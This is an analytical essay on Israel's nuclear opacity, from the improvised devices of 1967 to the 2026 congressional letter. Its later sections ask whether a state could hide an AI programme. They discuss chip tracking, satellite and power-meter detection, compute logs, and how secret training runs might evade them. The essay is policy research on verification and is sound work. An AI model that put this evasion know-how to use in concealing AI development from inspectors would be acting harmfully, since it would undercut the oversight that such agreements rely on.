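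The plan for using a device came from Colonel Yitzhak Ya'akov, the army's liaison with the weapons scientists. In *Interview with Yitzhak 'Ya’tza' Ya’akov by Avner Cohen* (1999), he describes an operation called Shimshon (Hebrew for Samson). Ya'akov said he took the order to Rabin for approval and had two large helicopters for the mission. Shine's *Research questions whether Israel considered 1967 atomic blast* places the proposed explosion on a mountain about 20 kilometres from an Egyptian military complex at Abu Ageila. A small paratroop force would have distracted Egyptian soldiers while the team prepared the device. Ya'akov said his team was ready by 5 June, in case Israel faced defeat.

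Shimon Peres, then an opposition politician, seems to have proposed instead that Israel test a device before the fighting began, to prevent the war. Cohen infers this from a veiled passage in Peres's memoirs. Moshe Dayan, the new defence minister, told the physicist Yuval Ne'eman that the capability was "not for now, maybe for the next round".

It is doubtful that Israel could have carried out either idea. Zvi Tzur, Dayan's chief aide, said in 2001 that Israel "didn't even have that option" of a test. He recalled asking Ya'akov and Israel Dostrovsky, the head of the nuclear programme, to find out whether a test was possible, but said he did not intend to carry one out. The Jerusalem Post's *Flouting the nuclear taboo* reports that the idea lasted only 24 hours and never became feasible. The historian Michael Oren said the claims "did not hold water". Somfalvi's *Israeli researcher refutes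 NYT report that Israel had nuclear bomb in '67* reports that a researcher denied Israel had a bomb at the time.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a bomb. Ya'akov said that Israel had not yet developed one, and a hastily assembled device was not a weapon that an aircraft could drop. He was also recalling events from 32 years earlier and had already written a fictional version of them. But Mardor's diary supports his account of the assembly, and a second witness, Elie Geisler, said that he guarded the plutonium core of one device. Cohen concludes that Israel could improvise a device but that its leaders never seriously considered a demonstration.

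The devices could not have deterred Egypt before 5 June, because Egypt did not know about them. American policymakers did not know either, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New Research Examines the Nuclear Dimensions of the 1967 Middle East War* (2019), so their warning to Nasser was not an attempt to avoid a nuclear war. In the simple model, the warning raised L, the loss Egypt would suffer by attacking, without changing p. An ally's threat can protect a state while its own weapon is unfinished or secret.

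The crisis may also have made it harder for Israel to stop. Cohen thinks Eshkol was undecided about nuclear weapons before May 1967. He suggests that Israel might have signed the NPT if the treaty had been ready that year and the war had not happened. This is speculative, since the people running the programme badly wanted a usable weapon. Still, the fear of attack gave them a reason to finish one immediately.

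### Why did nobody attack South Africa?

South Africa was most exposed between August 1977, when its test site became public knowledge, and November 1979, when it had its first device with a highly enriched uranium core. Foreign governments thought it might be weeks away from a nuclear test. The formal models suggest that this was a dangerous time, but no one bombed South Africa's enrichment plant.

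Ambiguity is a poor explanation for why no one attacked South Africa's nuclear program, since the governments most alarmed by it had little to gain from an attack. The United States and France had easier ways to apply pressure, and the Soviet Union could work through those two governments. Moscow had a motive to stop South Africa from getting a bomb, but bombing a plant near Pretoria would have meant a war far from Soviet territory, against a country that Western governments might feel they had to defend.

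South Africa's neighbours had a stronger grievance but lacked the means to attack. Angola was at least 1,000 kilometres from the enrichment plant. Mozambique was much closer, but South Africa's conventional forces could have retaliated heavily. In the simple model, G was probably negative for these countries even when they thought p was close to zero.

In the 1980s, fear of a South African bomb may have made Cuban commanders in Angola more cautious, but their troops still advanced. South Africa's record is therefore weak evidence that ambiguity prevents attacks.

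### Israel's attacks on unfinished programmes

Israel has attacked nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and the United States joined the attacks on Iran. None of the three countries is known to have had a nuclear weapon at the time.

| Date | Target | What was public | How far the programme had got |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1981 | The Osiraq reactor in Iraq | Iraq had declared the reactor, and it was under IAEA safeguards | The reactor was not yet running |
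| September 2007 | A suspected reactor in eastern Syria | Syria had kept the building's purpose secret | The building was nearly complete |
| June 2025 | Enrichment plants and other sites in Iran | Iran had declared its main plants, and inspectors visited them | Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent |
| 2026 | Iranian sites, including Natanz | Inspectors could no longer account for much of the enriched uranium | Earlier attacks had damaged the main plants |

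Neither openness nor secrecy reliably protects a nuclear programme from attack. Rabin worried in 1965 that the world would accept an Egyptian raid on Dimona, and in 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under international safeguards. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, and many of the targets were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards.

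Bas and Coe expect an attacker to wait until a bomb seems imminent, but the two reactors only loosely fit this pattern. Iraq was probably still years from a bomb in 1981. Israel had a different deadline, the startup of the Osiraq reactor, because bombing a running reactor can spread radioactive material. An attack after startup would have been much harder to justify, even though Iraq would still have had to produce plutonium and build a weapon.

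Iran in 2025 fits better, since it had enriched uranium that needed little further work to reach weapon grade, but its intentions were unclear. Iran said it did not want a bomb, and Israel said Iran was moving towards one. After the June attacks, Iran restricted inspections, so outsiders knew less about the uranium that remained. Bas and Coe's model predicts that suspicion will grow in this situation. However, Iran's missiles and its conflict with Israel gave the attackers other reasons to fight again in 2026.

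Secrecy may have helped Syria after the attack in 2007. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and Israel did not publicly admit to bombing it until 2018. President Bashar al-Assad therefore faced less pressure to retaliate, and the two countries avoided a war. Iran could not do the same in 2025, because both the attacks and their targets were public.

An attack may also persuade a government to hide its programme better or try harder to get a bomb. Iraq pursued uranium enrichment in secret after losing Osiraq, and inspectors discovered the extent of that work only after the 1991 Gulf War. In the simple model, such a response lowers the value of a preventive attack, because the attacker may only delay the bomb and will know less about the programme next time.

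### Does the danger end once a state is armed?

A finished weapon makes a preventive attack less attractive, because the attacker can no longer stop the state from getting one and risks retaliation. No country has tried to destroy Israel's arsenal by force since 1967. But Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when it almost certainly had nuclear weapons, so Bas and Coe's result that there is no war once a state has them does not always hold in practice.

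Israel's weapons have not stopped enemies from firing at Dimona either. Iraq launched missiles towards the site in February 1991, and Iran hit the nearby town in March 2026 in retaliation for the Natanz attack. Neither country could have expected to disarm Israel this way, since Israel had already made its plutonium and the location of its warheads is secret. Israel's attacks on other countries' nuclear sites may now put its own at greater risk, because they give an enemy a precedent for hitting Dimona without trying to start a nuclear war.

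Ambiguity also has little to do with Israel's protection today, since Iran and most other governments are sure that Israel is armed. It mattered more around 1967, when Israel had its first devices but Egypt did not know. A state in that position could retaliate, but its rival may still think the programme is unfinished and attack to stop it. In the simple model, a rival that puts the chance that the state is armed at 0.2 will attack, and it will lose 90 if the state has just finished its bomb.

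## What does Israel's silence cost, and should it end?

Silence now adds little to Israel's deterrent, because its enemies already believe it has nuclear weapons. Defenders of the silence rely more on diplomatic arguments, saying that it spares Arab governments a public challenge and saves the United States from having to apply its own non-proliferation laws to an ally. Critics reply that the silence weakens oversight in Israel and leaves Americans poorly informed about a country they have been fighting beside since February 2026.

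### Would an announcement start an arms race?

Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN in November 2026 that an Israeli announcement might pressure other countries in the region to follow suit. He added that a "runaway nuclear arms race" would be bad for American policy. His argument applies even if other countries would learn nothing new, because an official declaration would help any minister who already wanted a bomb.

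Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all started nuclear programmes despite Israel's silence, though Kroenig could reply that more countries would have done so if Israel had been open. Mordechai Vanunu's photographs convinced foreign experts in 1986 that Israel had a nuclear arsenal. In December 2006 Robert Gates, the incoming American defence secretary, told a Senate committee under oath that Iran was surrounded by nuclear powers, including "the Israelis to the west". No Arab government is known to have started a weapons programme in response to either disclosure. But these cases are an imperfect test of what an official admission would do, because Israel admitted nothing on either occasion and its neighbours could go on saying nothing too.

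The records of governments that considered building a bomb and decided against it would be better evidence. Kroenig's case would be much stronger if Egyptian cabinet papers showed that ministers chose not to pursue a bomb because Israel had not announced its own, but those papers are closed.

Who makes the announcement also matters. Kroenig was discussing a statement by Israel, whereas American critics mostly want their own government to speak. *Israel has nukes. It's time to admit it*, a 2024 guest article in The Washington Post, argued that Israel was in effect no longer silent and that Washington's "forced silence" should end as well. A brief American acknowledgement would probably embarrass Arab governments less than an Israeli declaration, though they might assume Israel had agreed to it.

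### Would American law cut off aid?

In 1976 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Stuart Symington that barred economic and military aid to any country that imported or exported enrichment or reprocessing technology without accepting IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. Mondoweiss' *There is a long history of members of Congress* (2026), an article on an advocacy site, quotes the State Department's summary of the amendment. In 1977 Congress moved reprocessing into a separate amendment by Senator John Glenn, which also covered nuclear explosions.

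Brian McDonald, writing on a Times of Israel blog in June 2026, warned that a formal American finding that Israel has nuclear weapons would automatically trigger both amendments. It would then end nearly all American aid, about $3.8 billion a year. The wording of the laws makes this doubtful, because they penalise particular acts and possessing a bomb is not one of them. Both amendments are now part of the Arms Export Control Act:

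| Act that can end aid | Dates covered | How it might apply to Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Importing or exporting enrichment technology without full safeguards | On or after 4 August 1977 | Only if Israel has made such a transfer since then |
| Importing or exporting reprocessing technology | On or after 4 August 1977 | The French plant at Dimona is too old to count |
| Exploding a nuclear device, for a country that the NPT does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state | Since 1994 | The 1979 flash is too old to count |

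Each rule also requires the president to determine that the act took place, which no president has done for Israel.

The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that the Symington Amendment had no effect on countries, such as Israel, whose nuclear transfers came before it. Mondoweiss calls this debatable because the text contains no cut-off date. That is a fair reading of the 1976 version, but the current law has a cut-off date, so Hersh's conclusion holds today.

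An admission could still cause legal trouble by prompting questions about what Israel has imported since 1977. If a relevant purchase were discovered, the president could waive the enrichment rule only after receiving reliable assurances that Israel would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. Israel could hardly give such assurances after announcing that it had nuclear weapons, so Congress might have to pass an exemption. A published State Department legal opinion would clarify how the government reads these laws, but only a record of Israel's imports could show whether it had broken them.

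The threat of losing American military aid may soon be a much weaker reason for Israel's silence. CNN reports that in early November President Trump suggested the aid, worth nearly $4 billion, might stop at the end of the year, saying Israel no longer needed it.

### Who oversees the programme?

Avner Cohen's main objection is that opacity is hard to reconcile with democracy. In 2009 he proposed a law to govern the Israel Atomic Energy Commission, in INSS's *Nuclear Legislation for Israel*. It would show that the rule of law applies even to the country's most sensitive security work, and would publicly define what the commission is. Such a law could establish who appoints the commission's head or which members of the Knesset review its budget. Israel did something similar with the Shin Bet, its domestic security service, which worked for decades without a statute until the Knesset passed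 one in 2002. That law did not require the service to publish its operations.

The present policy limits this reform, because although a law on the commission need not mention weapons, a law on who may order their use would acknowledge that they exist. Cohen went further in his 2010 book *The Worst-Kept Secret*, arguing that Israel should gradually move towards acknowledgement. Starting with legislation would let the government see how other countries reacted before it said anything about the arsenal.

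Earlier crises partly support his concern about oversight. The programme's scientists apparently acted without political orders in 1967, and Moshe Dayan reportedly did not wait for Golda Meir's consent in 1973. But Meir stopped him, so civilian control worked in the end.

Both cases are more than 50 years old, and the present arrangements may be much better. Israel's state comptroller could settle that without revealing secrets by reporting whether any Knesset members receive the programme's budgets and accident reports, and whether they can question its staff.

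Defenders can reply that Israelis have already consented. Cohen himself wrote in 2009 that no other Israeli security policy had as much public support. This is awkward for critics who appeal to democracy, but people who support keeping the arsenal secret may still want someone outside the programme to check it. Pollsters could ask about the two separately.

The Dimona reactor raises separate safety concerns. It is ageing, and The Times of Israel's *Israel has some 90 nuclear bombs* (2026) reports that experts think it may be hard to replace. After Israel struck more Iranian nuclear sites in March, The Cipher Brief's *How close the Iran war came to a nuclear disaster* reported a warning that Iran might target Dimona again.

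The public cannot judge how dangerous the reactor is without a safety record from the site. An outside inspection of the reactor's ageing parts would help, as would an estimate of how much radioactive material a missile strike could release. Israel acknowledges operating the reactor, so it could publish the inspection results and the estimate without saying anything about weapons.

### Disclosure as a threat

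Louis René Beres, an American political scientist, also wants Israel to say more, but his reason is deterrence. He has long argued for "selective disclosure". An enemy may believe that Israel has nuclear weapons but think that they are too destructive for Israel to use, or that a first strike could destroy them. Beres wants Israel to reveal just enough about the weapons' explosive power and protection to remove these doubts.

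Beres and Cohen would therefore have Israel disclose different things. Cohen's law might not tell an enemy anything new about the bombs, and Israel could follow Beres's advice without giving the Knesset any more control. Kroenig's warning about an arms race applies more strongly to Beres's advice, because a government that describes its smaller weapons suggests that it might use them.

In *Nuclear risks to Israel*, an opinion article published in June, Beres (2026) warned of enemy hacking, computer malfunction and miscalculation. Disclosure might make an enemy's miscalculation less likely, but it would do nothing about a faulty computer. The kind of independent oversight Cohen wants would be more useful for preventing malfunctions.

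Beres would be right about deterrence if Iranian records showed that planners fired on Israel because they thought its bombs were too large to use or too easy to destroy. No such records are public. Captured Iraqi records are evidence against this view, since Saddam Hussein fully expected Israel to threaten him with the bomb. If Iran judged its missile attacks too limited to bring a nuclear response, a description of Israel's bombs would not have stopped it.

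### The letter from 30 Democrats

The dispute in Washington began at a hearing on 25 March 2026. Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, asked Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, about Israel's nuclear capabilities. DiNanno said he could not comment and would have to refer Castro "to the Israelis", according to *US Arms Control Official Refuses To Comment*.

On 4 May Rep. Joaquin Castro and 29 other House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about Israel's nuclear weapons. *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (Rostampour, 2026) calls the letter a rare congressional challenge to the policy that grew out of the 1969 understanding between President Nixon and Prime Minister Meir. The full text, published by Castro's office (2026), contains 11 questions. The lawmakers ask for basic facts, such as how many warheads and launchers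 Israel has. They also ask whether Israel has told American officials when it would use nuclear weapons in the war with Iran, and what the administration would do if Israel used them. In the last three questions, they ask who forbids American officials to discuss the subject.

The letter's signatories also say they are ready to legislate if disclosure triggers non-proliferation laws. As precedents, they cite the Hyde Act, which opened the way to nuclear trade with India, and presidential waivers for Pakistan.

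They asked for answers by 18 May. The State Department replied on 1 June that it does not comment publicly on "specific platforms and postures", and referred them to the Israeli government. Two days later Castro questioned Rubio in a hearing. Rubio said that most of the world assesses that Israel has the weapons, called American silence a feature of foreign policy, and suggested that Castro could get a fuller answer in a classified setting.

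### Fighting beside an undeclared nuclear power

Castro told CNN that the American policy "has become reckless and dangerous". He thinks it is risky to fight alongside Israel without knowing its "red line" for nuclear use. The letter cites two statements from the autumn of 2023 as reasons for unease about that line. Tally Gotliv, a Knesset member from the governing Likud party, publicly called for using a "Doomsday weapon". The heritage minister, Amichai Eliyahu, said that dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza was "one of the possibilities". Neither controlled the arsenal, but Israel has published no doctrine that would let an outsider confidently dismiss such remarks.

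This is a serious problem if American commanders and officials don't know Israel's intentions. Rubio did not say whether they do. Castro's complaint shows only that Congress lacks the information, and a classified briefing could fix that without either government saying anything publicly. A public acknowledgement might not reveal Israel's red line anyway, since Britain and France both declare their arsenals but stay vague about when they would use them. The decisive evidence is what Israel has told Washington in private, including any assurance that it would not use nuclear weapons in this war.

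But Castro wants more than a briefing. He told a reporter in May that he could accept secret answers to some of the questions, but not to whether Israel has nuclear weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### One standard for everyone?

That demand makes more sense as a response to the charge of a double standard. The letter lists seven other countries whose nuclear weapons the United States openly acknowledges, from Britain to North Korea, and asks for the same treatment of Israel. All seven have tested and announced their weapons, and Iran, unlike Israel, joined the NPT and promised not to build any. These differences justify treating Israel differently under the treaty, but they do not explain why American officials are not allowed to repeat what a declassified American estimate concluded in 1974.

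The letter goes too far in arguing that silence makes coherent non-proliferation policy in the Middle East impossible. It itself mentions the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States negotiated while keeping silent about Israel. It also quotes the Saudi crown prince saying in 2023 that his country would have to get a bomb if Iran did, which is evidence about Iran's influence rather than Israel's.

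A more modest charge, that the double standard loses the United States some cooperation, is easier to defend. Arab governments have raised Israel's arsenal at NPT conferences for decades. Diplomatic records could show whether they refused something they would otherwise have accepted, or used the complaint to excuse decisions they had already made. If the losses are real, they are a reason for the United States to acknowledge the arsenal publicly, since a classified briefing cannot answer a public complaint. Israel would not have to announce anything itself, and an Israeli announcement is the step most likely to cause the reaction Kroenig fears.

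By December neither government had changed its policy. Castro told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz in November that he was still seeking a clear answer, so any private briefing had evidently not satisfied him. He plans to use the tools of the majority in the next Congress, which Democrats will control from January, according to a Turkish report of the interview, Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'de bir ilk*. Committee majorities can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but they cannot easily make a president declassify the answers, and no Republican signed the letter.

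## Could a state keep its AI capability opaque?

Any government can refuse to discuss its AI systems, as Israel refuses to discuss its nuclear weapons, but keeping outsiders from working out what it has is harder. A state with a large AI programme could hardly hide that the programme exists. It could probably hide its best system's capabilities for some months, and perhaps hide how it uses that system for longer.

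### How AI differs from a bomb programme

Six conditions helped Israel, and to a lesser extent South Africa, keep nuclear weapons opaque. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, meets few of them.

| Condition | In the nuclear cases | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Governments controlled the staff, budgets and records | No. Companies build the leading systems |
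| Few sites | The secret work took place at a handful of guarded sites | Partly. The largest data centres are too big to hide, but smaller ones are numerous |
| Slow change | Israel has relied on the same reactor since the 1960s | No. Capabilities change within months |
| A recognisable threshold | A nuclear test is a clear event that a state can avoid | No. Nothing corresponds to a test |
| A protecting ally | The United States stopped questioning Israel. South Africa had no such ally | Possibly, for a few countries |
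| No need to use the product | A bomb can deter while it sits in storage | Mostly no. An AI system has to run to be useful |

Companies need customers and investors, so they have to advertise what their systems can do. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) describes how two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were preparing to go public while assuring governments that their models were safe. OpenAI publicly announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, even though only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that area. A government could take over a developer and impose secrecy, but by then customers and former employees would already know a good deal.

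Letting outsiders use a model also gives information away. In distillation, a rival sends the model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists this among the ways to catch up with a leading developer. A state could prevent distillation by reserving the model for its own officials and scientists, but it would lose the revenue from selling access.

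Rapid change makes AI secrets less durable than nuclear ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. A rival's knowledge of a secret model soon goes out of date, but the advantage of having the model soon fades too, because another developer may publish one that is just as good.

A government would find it hard to apply Israel's non-introduction formula to AI, because there is no clear threshold, like a nuclear test, that it could refrain from crossing. Even specialists struggle to say how capable a model is. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

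An ally could help a state conceal its AI capability by staying silent, but the ally might also be the supplier and so know the secret, as France did at Dimona. The supply of AI chips depends on very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and that ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them. Most governments that wanted a secret AI programme would therefore have to buy chips from a supplier that could count how many they bought.

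### What outsiders can see

Analysts can trace most AI chips to an owner. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

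Sales records cannot prove where a chip ends up. Allen told a congressional committee in his *Written Testimony* that, according to industry sources, smugglers were moving Nvidia's H100 chips on a large scale by early 2024.

Researchers find data centres through news reports and satellite images. They then use permits and company documents to estimate a site's power, computing capacity and cost, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power for its computers, cost $9 billion and holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. It identifies Google as the owner of the chips but does not establish who uses them, and it labels its suggestion that Google DeepMind does "speculative".

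404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that a site's real cooling capacity might be twice or half its model's estimate, and that Epoch misses many sites below 100 megawatts. The large sites Epoch has catalogued hold only 15 per cent of frontier chips. Outsiders therefore know more about who owns the chips than about where they are, and they know least about what they are used for.

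Electricity records offer another clue, since a data centre draws a lot of power day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings falls after hours. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also have steady demand, and a foreign government may not be able to get the records. A state might also generate the power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

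Hiring has received less attention. Only two of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would monitor where researchers work. Yet researchers who stop publishing can reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov warned Stalin about a possible American bomb after noticing that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A government that moved well-known AI researchers into secret work would run the same risk.

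Published models are the best evidence of capability because anyone can test them, and sales figures give some idea of how widely people use them. But a published model shows only the minimum its developer can do.

### Why compute is a poor guide to capability

A developer's private systems can be well ahead of its public ones, and photographs of its data centres could not reveal the gap. In December 2026, Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

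Outsiders also typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used for training, as its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

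*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, which is consistent with the word "most".

Estimating a state's AI capability from its compute is harder than estimating Israel's arsenal was. A reactor's power and running time largely determine how much plutonium it makes, but a better algorithm gets more capability from the same amount of compute.

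Even direct measurements of training can mislead observers about a model's capability. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well.

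The direction of Anthropic's correction is worrying for anyone looking for a secret project. Analysts can observe a public model's capability and estimate how much compute it took. If they underestimate the developer's algorithms, they will overestimate its compute. With a secret model, they would have to guess the capability from the chips, and the same mistake would make them underestimate it. They could also overestimate the capability, since a country may have many chips but use them badly or mainly to serve customers.

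### What companies disclosed in 2026

OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss on 22 November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The record covered 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used it to calculate that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Kaplan released Anthropic's loss curve in response.

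In cryptography, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details in July of attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) revealed much less about more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer "post-quantum" encryption standards were unaffected.

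The secrecy was only partial because other organisations had to replace their encryption. The US National Security Agency had called for an immediate move to the new standards three days earlier. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said he had been briefed but could not give all the details, and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common methods, were at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. A government that wanted to read other countries' messages would have had a strong reason to say nothing.

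Anthropic also let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers where redactions mattered. This is a clear improvement on the American visits to Dimona, where the visiting teams did not know what their hosts had left out. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will also embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk staff.

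Companies made all these choices, although Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely about the cryptography findings. The companies wanted to reassure the public and persuade competitors to accept common limits. A government set on secrecy would not share those motives, and it could punish people who talked. The disclosures are good evidence that a developer can hide a model for months, but weak evidence of how long it could keep the model secret from a determined foreign intelligence service.

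### Could other governments find a secret project?

Anthropic's compute figures make a fairly small secret project more plausible. The table below combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of data centres of different sizes with a simple calculation of training time:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)

The table assumes that an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40 per cent of that capacity. The last column uses 10²⁵ operations because McCandlish said Anthropic now recommends that threshold for regulating models.

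| H100s or equivalent | What might be visible from above | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large industrial site | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment too big for an ordinary building of that size | 290 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 290 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 8 years |

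These times cover only the final training run. Developers need chips for experiments and for running the finished model too. A secret project would also have to discover or steal algorithms as good as Anthropic's.

Satellites are most useful for detecting sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, which draw at least 10 megawatts. In one test, software analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above that level and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They think a state could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though this would be difficult at the upper end.

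*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) agrees that sites with more than 100,000 chips are hard to hide. But it says that giving other countries justified confidence that nobody is running a secret project on undeclared chips is a significant challenge. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more optimistic about a related case, in which the training is spread over many places. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, thinks several detection methods together would make such an operation very unlikely to stay secret, assuming that countries have already agreed to a pause and are enforcing it.

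Inspectors could learn much more if the state cooperated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using the methods that rely on people fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until researchers improve them.

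Some of that research has since appeared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter that can detect when someone is training a model while pretending to run a finished one. The meter detected most disguised training runs within a day, and the most effective disguise nearly doubled the compute required. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that companies log every job their chips perform and that auditors check the logs. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

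Meters and logs are of little use if a state refuses to admit inspectors. The IAEA could reconstruct South Africa's uranium production only after the government opened its records. Without such access, other countries would have to rely on satellites, chip sales, intercepted messages and informants. A large workforce may yield less information from informants than its size suggests. About 1,000 people worked on South Africa's bombs, yet American intelligence did not know how many bombs the country had.

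### Existence, level and use

The existence of a national AI programme would be the hardest thing to hide. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips is visible from space, and its suppliers know about it. But a country with a large commercial AI industry could hide one government project inside it, because the buildings and chips would have an innocent explanation, as South Africa's enrichment plant did. A country without such an industry would have to explain why it was buying the chips, or smuggle them. I think it could hide a site of around 10,000 H100s for a time, but it would struggle to find enough skilled researchers without anyone noticing. So South Africa's posture, which left outsiders unsure whether it had any weapons, seems possible for a particular AI system but not for a leading country's whole programme.

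The level of capability is easier to hide. Outsiders can take a country's best public model as a minimum, but they have nothing like Israel's plutonium stock from which to calculate a maximum. But an AI secret would probably not last nearly as long as Israel's has, because researchers change jobs and rivals make the same discoveries, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they separately found weaknesses in cryptography.

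Some uses of AI are easier for a state to hide than others. If it used a secret model to read intercepted messages or plan military operations, other countries might never find out. A cyberattack would leave evidence, but the victim might be unable to tell whether an AI system had carried it out. Using AI to develop better AI would be especially hard to observe, since the work happens inside data centres that already exist for AI research. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. A government might likewise not know quite how capable its secret AI programme was, whereas Israel's leaders presumably know how many warheads they have.

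## Would opacity about AI deter rivals or provoke them?

A state that kept silent about its AI might make rivals more cautious about attacking the country but give them a stronger reason to attack the AI programme. The risk of such an attack would be greatest if rivals thought the programme was about to produce a lasting advantage. I know of no government that has attacked another's AI programme for this reason, so the debate relies mostly on argument, with some support from exercises, formal models and an experiment.

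### Why an AI lead resembles an unfinished bomb

A country can tolerate Israel's nuclear weapons as long as it does not threaten Israel's survival. An AI lead might be harder to tolerate because it could keep growing. A state whose AI systems could do AI research might use them to build successively better systems until it had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects this fear to the idea, dating back to Thucydides, that wars start when one power grows faster than another.

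If the fear is justified, a rival loses by waiting even if nobody attacks it. A state watching its neighbour build a bomb also loses by waiting, but its reason for a preventive attack mostly disappears once the bomb is finished. An AI programme may never reach that point, because a rival can always hope to stop the next system.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people, with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike is worth launching only if the prize is larger than:

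(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

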